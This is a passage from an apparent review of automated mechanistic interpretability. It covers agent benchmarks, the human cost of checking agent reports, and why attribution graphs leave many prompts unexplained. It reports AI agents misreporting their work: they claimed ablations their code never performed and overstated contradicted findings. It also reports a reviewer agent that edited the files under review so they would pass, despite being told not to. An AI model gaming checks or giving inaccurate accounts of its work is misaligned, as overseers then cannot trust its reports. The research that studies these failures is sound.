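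| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description, from 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The results for general roles overstate how well the agents do, because 72 of the 163 components are "mappers" and an agent that always answered "mapper" would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are closer to what an analyst needs, and the best average score for them is only 0.59. The circuits are also tiny compared with an attribution graph, averaging about two components each.

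The stronger models usually based their first hypotheses on what they had observed. They failed more often later, when their test plans were incomplete, their code crashed, or they could not settle on a hypothesis. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans, but only about half of its code ran.

HyVE also did fairly well on an ordinary model. In a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components. GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and another 3 in part. Other researchers had already published this circuit, so the models may have partly recalled the answers here too.

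Other projects aim to combine these skills with larger searches. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents InterpAgent, which proposes, tests and revises explanations of single features and records every test. Its developers leave circuit tracing for later work. Lange (2026), in *Agentic Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes agents that would trace circuits as a human researcher does and help improve the features. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, instead use "agentic interpretability" to mean a conversation in which the model under study helps a person understand it. They consider this less suitable for high-stakes cases in which the model might be deceptive.

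### Stronger models and the cost of checking

Agents will probably improve. Many of HyVE's failures came from faulty code or incomplete plans, and the large differences between the four models suggest that better models would fail less often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already ran 93% of its code without error. InterpAgent's developers expect stronger models to produce sharper hypotheses and better test cases. Newer models have since surpassed the models used in all of these studies, so an agent built today would probably do better.

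Stronger models would not solve every problem, though. A newer model has probably seen more published circuits in training, so its scores on replication tests could rise even if its analysis did not improve. A model that writes better can also make a wrong mechanism sound more convincing, so a reviewer has to look harder for the mistake.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) argues that the bottleneck has already moved from running experiments to "reviewing and trusting" the agents that run them. He describes agents that claimed to have removed components from a model when their code had not removed them. In one case, an agent's validation only checked whether a component was on a list of components. Someone who read only the agent's report, and not its code, would not have noticed.

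Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (*The Story is Not the Science*, 2026) measured how long such checking takes. Three of them reviewed 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people. They had to compare the claims with the evidence, rerun the code and test whether the findings carried over to new models or data. Each review took 2.2 hours on average, and reviews of the research by people often took more than 3.35 hours.

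The review time of 2.2 hours is longer than the usual estimate of one to two hours for analysing a graph by hand. The comparison is loose, since each review covered a whole research project and an agent's report on one graph should be shorter. Still, checking could easily use up the time that an agent saves. If a review takes $w$ hours and a share $g$ of the reports are reliable, the human time per reliable report is $w/g$. With $w = 2.2$ and half the reports reliable, that is 4.4 hours, within the earlier range of 4 to 8 hours for a satisfying account by hand. With 20-minute reviews and the same share of reliable reports, it would be 40 minutes.

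The reviews by Bai and colleagues suggest that skipping the check would be unwise. About 80% of the projects had at least one problem with coherence, such as a missing significance test or a conclusion that the results did not support, and over 90% had at least one with reproducibility. In an IOI replication, the agent's circuit preserved −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one, but the agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that such errors come from the agent remembering the published result. In another project, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

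Software can do some of the checking. MechEvalAgent, the reviewer that Bai and colleagues built on Claude Code, usually took under 30 minutes to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a person's. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the human reviewers had identified, plus 51 others. Some of those others may be matters of interpretation, such as repeated code that it marked as redundant and people did not. It also had more chances to find problems, because each review ran three times and a failure in any run counted.

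If all the problems are genuine and people and MechEvalAgent find them independently, the overlap gives a rough estimate of the total. MechEvalAgent found 118 problems, including 67 of the 87 found by people, or 77%. If it found the same share of all the problems, there were about 153 in total. Together, people and MechEvalAgent found 138, so both would have missed about 15. The true number could be higher, because software may also miss the subtle mistakes that people miss.

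In early runs, the automatic reviewer sometimes edited the files it was reviewing so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files to prevent it. Chenhao Tan adds that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the agents that do the evaluating. Even if another agent checks the reviewer, a person still has to decide when the checks are good enough.

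Agents can at least make their reports faster to check. Patel and colleagues require their judge model to justify each score with a sentence that names particular features or groups, so a reader knows where to look in the graph. An agent could list the path it followed, the interventions it ran and the result that would have refuted its explanation. A reviewer could then rerun the most important intervention with a matched control before reading the rest of the report.

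Someone with many reports could also check a sample. At 2.2 hours each, reviewing 1,000 reports would take 2,200 hours, while reviewing 30 chosen at random would take 66. If all 30 were correct, the error rate in the whole set would very likely be below 10%, because

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04.$$

If a tenth of the reports were wrong, there would be a 4% chance of finding no errors among the 30. But the sample doesn't show whether any given unchecked report is right, so anyone relying on one would still need to check it.

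## Prompts that faster analysis does not explain

An agent that reads graphs quickly and accurately is still limited to what the graphs contain, unless it runs further experiments on the model. Birardi and Paulo describe their grouping method as working "entirely downstream of attribution", and the other labelling and grouping methods also start from a finished set of features. Faster software can therefore help when an analysis fails for lack of time, but not when it fails because the graph lacks the necessary information.

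Ameisen and colleagues describe four limitations that can leave a prompt unexplained even when the analyst has enough time. The graph takes attention patterns as given, error nodes block the path, the features that matter may be inactive, and the features may be too specific or too general. Automation helps much more with the last two than with the first two.

### Attention patterns taken as given

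An attribution graph doesn't show why the model attended to one position and not another. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which this omission mattered little, but they found that it made their graphs "essentially useless" on many other prompts.

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to features that promote "Sally" at the end. These edges show that the model copied the name, but not how it found the right word to copy. Earlier research on small models explained such copying by induction heads, which attend to a token because the token before it matches the current one. The newer method therefore explains less on this prompt than the older one did.

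In another example, Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for its answer, "B", leads back to the letter B and to a feature for text that follows "(b)". The graph does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

More hours on this graph would not help, but experiments outside it did. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they were important. An agent could run the same kind of search over hundreds of questions, but it would first have to notice that the graph had skipped the important step. The usual scores, replacement and completeness, do not reveal this. They fall when influence comes from error nodes, but the path that copies "Sally" runs through ordinary features and so counts as explained.

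Pruning can also remove features that direct attention. In the graph for completing "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. An agent could look for such cases by removing a feature from the original model twice, once with the attention patterns fixed and once with them free to change. A large difference between the results would show that the feature affects attention, but not how it does so.

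### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing information to the graph. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, which depends on the residual stream at the position that attends (the query), $\mathbf{x}_q$, and at the position it may attend to (the key), $\mathbf{x}_k$:

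$$s = \mathbf{x}_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k.$$

$W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. If $\mathbf{x}_q$ is a sum of feature vectors $\mathbf{f}_i$ with activations $a_i$, and $\mathbf{x}_k$ is a sum of vectors $\mathbf{g}_j$ with activations $b_j$, the score splits into one term per pair of features:

$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\; \mathbf{f}_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\mathbf{g}_j.$$

If an "aunt" feature at the query has activation 2, a "name of an aunt" feature at the key has activation 3, and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The score also includes terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

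The analyst also needs to know which heads carry each edge. This is hard to compute when two features are several layers apart, because the signal can take many routes. With ten heads per layer and the option to bypass any layer, five layers allow $11^5$, or about 161,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge only joins neighbouring layers. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

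$$\alpha_h\, a_s a_t\,(\mathbf{v}_t \cdot M_h \mathbf{v}_s),$$

where $\alpha_h$ is the attention from the target's position to the source's, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations, $\mathbf{v}_s$ and $\mathbf{v}_t$ are the feature vectors, and the matrix $M_h$ determines what the head writes when it reads a given vector.

With this method, the researchers could explain much more of the Aunt Sally prompt. The heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already carried the information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features only where the copying heads use them to compute attention, Haiku stopped copying and predicted generic names for an aunt. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, possibly because other heads compensate. When they held the other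 heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads.

On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the context requires a choice. The researchers supported this explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C.

The method also revealed how Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does so when it does not. The researchers had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question. The features on "banana" differ only slightly between the two prompts, and not in a way that explains the answers, so an analyst needs to see which heads carry the edges. Replacing a "yellow"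 feature with a "red" one when computing attention changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

These explanations require the analyst to read much more. With 100 active features at each of two positions, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs. The software ranks them by size, but several independent kinds of pair can matter at once. For example, when the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue", one interaction matches "Mary" with the word after "Mary", and another matches names of aunts with one another.

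Even a full list of pairs explains only the score, not the attention itself. The model converts scores into shares that add up to 1, so positions compete with one another. If two positions have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} = 73\%$$

of the attention. If the second score falls to −1, the first position gets 95%, although its own score has not changed. An analyst may therefore have to explain why a head did not attend somewhere else. The data include these negative effects, but Kamath and colleagues can so far find the important ones only by manual inspection.

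The new graphs also lose some advantages of transcoders. Edges through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may describe the model's behaviour only very close to this one prompt. Paths are probably longer too, since every edge stops at the next layer. Kamath and colleagues tried two designs that replace or decompose the attention layers, but errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graph.

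### Replacing the attention layers

A model can spread a single behaviour over several attention heads, which researchers call attention superposition, so examining one head at a time can be misleading. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. Lorsa splits an attention layer into units that a person can interpret individually, roughly as a transcoder does for an MLP layer.

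He and colleagues also replaced all the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer model. The resulting graph clearly showed the induction mechanism that is missing from the original Aunt Sally graph. They found no behaviour more interesting than this, which they attribute to the model's limited abilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about harder prompts.

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since applied the idea to a larger model. Its *Llamascopium* page dates its "complete replacement models", which combine transcoders with Lorsa, to 12 February 2026. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers the team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, and the site's *Qwen3-1.7B* page lists the release as April 2026. Outside researchers can therefore trace attention on an open model, which they could not do at the time of the joint report.

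In these graphs, circles represent transcoder features and triangles represent Lorsa units. For the triangles, the analyst consults separate dashboards and lists of the features and pairs of features that caused each unit to attend where it did. Labelling software built for ordinary features would have to interpret this information too. A label for an attention unit has to describe what the unit moves and when, but existing tools mostly describe the text on which a feature is active.

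Two other approaches also bring attention into the explanation:

- Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which queries and keys interact into a small number of interpretable parts. This could leave an analyst with less to read than thousands of pairs.
- *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the model's weights, so its graphs include parts of the attention layers. In one graph, removing all but one of the output parts of the third attention layer lowered the probability of the predicted token only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining part essentially destroyed the model's performance, probably because that part sets the general size of the activity. An analyst could easily mistake it for an important step in the reasoning.

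Draye and colleagues retrain the model to use fewer attention links, which also makes attention easier to read, but only in the retrained model.

### Error nodes

In some graphs, error nodes completely hide where the model's answer comes from. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware that searches for passwords, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refuses, and features related to refusal are active just before its answer. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so an analyst cannot trace the refusal back to what the model recognised in them. The transcoder probably does badly here because the text is unlike typical prompts.

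This is a particular problem for auditors, who often want to explain unusual inputs. It also extends beyond strange spelling. In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues found that error nodes are often "simply too prevalent" for them to trace the important circuits. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem with the question about World War II. After explaining how the model attends to the correct answer, they tried to find out how it determines which answer is correct, but error nodes hid the inputs from other positions.

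An agent could rewrite the malware request in ordinary spelling and get a readable graph. That graph might explain why Haiku refuses to write malware, but not how it interpreted the scrambled version. The agent could also replace Haiku's activity at one position at a time to find which words trigger the refusal. This would narrow down where the missing step occurs without describing it.

Automation is more useful for deciding which prompts not to analyze. Ameisen and colleagues use their graph scores to flag prompts on which the method performs poorly. Software can compute these scores before anyone opens the graph, so an analyst could save time by skipping the flagged prompts. This would not raise the share of prompts that people can explain.

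Raising that share requires better replacement models, and progress so far has been gradual. With *Cross-Layer TopK*, the share of influence that traces back to errors fell only from about 42% to 38%, averaged over 100 prompts. An average over ordinary prompts is also weak evidence about scrambled ones.

Matching the original model's output more closely does not necessarily raise the replacement score. In the joint report, the researchers trained GPT-2 transcoders further to make the replacement model's output probabilities match the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

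Graphs built from the model's own neurons avoid error nodes for the MLP layers, even when the text is strange. But neurons are harder to describe, so these graphs might only replace missing activity with activity that nobody can label.

### Features that stayed inactive

An attribution graph normally includes only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature that another feature has suppressed. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default when someone asks a question, but features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "basketball" partly because the "can't answer" features are suppressed. The usual graph leaves these features out because they are inactive.

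Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that Haiku named a wrong paper for a researcher because it recognised the researcher's name and wrongly treated the question as one it could answer. To explain a hallucination like this, an analyst has to find out why the features that would have prevented it were inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues found these features by pairing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking for features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2. It gets 5 from the default path on both prompts, and −6 from features for familiar names on the Jordan prompt. Its pre-activation is then −1 for Jordan and 5 for Batkin, so it is active only for Batkin. Once the analyst knows about the feature, the software can add it to the Jordan graph and calculate what suppressed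 it.

The missing information is therefore available, but someone has to know where to look. With 30 million features, a ten-token prompt has 300 million possible feature nodes, of which only about 2,350 are active at Haiku's average rate. An agent could help a great deal by writing many contrasting prompts that vary the name, question or format, then keeping the features whose activity consistently differs. It would still have to guess which contrast matters. For example, comparing Jordan with another famous player would not reveal the "can't answer" features, because they would be inactive on both prompts.

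Ameisen and colleagues also suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones become active. At one second per run, testing 2,350 features would take about 40 minutes. But if two familiar-name features each contributed −4 to the example feature, removing one would raise the example feature's pre-activation only from −3 to 1, which is still below the threshold. Testing every pair would take about 2.8 million runs, or 32 days of computing. Contrasting prompts can avoid this search because they change all the familiar-name features at once.

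### Features at the wrong level of detail

No single feature was active on all twelve "during" prompts, so an analyst looking for a general "say 'during'" feature will not find one, though each graph may contain a more specific feature with that effect. A smaller transcoder might help, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

Feature absorption, which is related to this splitting, occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. For example, a feature for US cities might be active on every US city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. An analyst who sees that the general feature is inactive on New York could wrongly conclude that the model does not treat New York as a US city.

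Automation is well suited to this problem because the relevant features are in the graphs. An agent could write hundreds of prompts that end in "during", collect the features that promote the word, and treat them as one group. Researchers already group features into supernodes within a single graph, and Arora and colleagues group neurons by their effects across a whole dataset. Researchers could also train transcoders with features at several levels of generality, as they have done with sparse autoencoders. The joint report raises the question of whether this would make graphs more interpretable.

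Merging features can't restore every kind of structure. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features for particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a lookup table. An agent could merge these features into an "addition" group without discovering the helix. Transcoder training rewards preserving information but not preserving the geometric relationships between the model's representations. To find such structure, an agent would need to compare many prompts and probably also examine the original model's activity.

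### How the failures divide

No published study appears to have counted why three quarters of prompts go unexplained, so it is unknown how many fail because information is missing and how many because analysts had too little time. Lindsey and colleagues describe when their methods tend to fail, but not how often each kind of failure occurs. Nor does anyone seem to have measured the yield again with attention attribution or complete replacement models. Published results show that newer methods can explain particular prompts that the original graphs could not, but not how many.

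The possible range is wide. If a share $\tau$ of the failures came only from a lack of time, unlimited analysis time would raise the yield from 25% to

$$0.25 + 0.75\,\tau.$$

This is 32.5% if a tenth of the failures are due to time and 62.5% if half are.

A prompt can also fail for several reasons at once, as the question about World War II shows. Suppose each of the four limitations independently blocks 30% of prompts. The yield would then be $0.7^4$, or 24%, close to Anthropic's estimate. Removing one limitation would raise it only to $0.7^3$, or 34%, because the other three would still block many of the same prompts. The 30% figure is invented, but this overlap is why a good solution for attention might raise the yield only modestly.

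The missing figure matters to an auditor because an analysis that finds nothing may have missed the problem. Lindsey and colleagues say such a result should lower suspicion of a model only very modestly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and an analysis has a 25% chance of detecting a real problem. If the analysis finds nothing and false alarms are rare, the chance that the problem exists falls only to about 7.7%. Repeating the same analysis faster would not lower that chance further if the graph lacks the relevant information.

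A fairly small study could estimate how many failures come from too little time and how many from graphs that lack information about attention. Researchers could sample prompts in advance, define what counts as a satisfying account, and give analysts two hours for each prompt. They could then randomly assign half of the failed prompts to ten more hours with the same graph, and the other half to two hours with a graph that traces attention. Successes with the same graph would suggest that the analysts had lacked time. A higher success rate with the attention graphs would suggest that the original graphs had lacked information about attention. With 100 prompts, and a quarter of them explained in the first two hours, the study would take at most about 650 analyst-hours.
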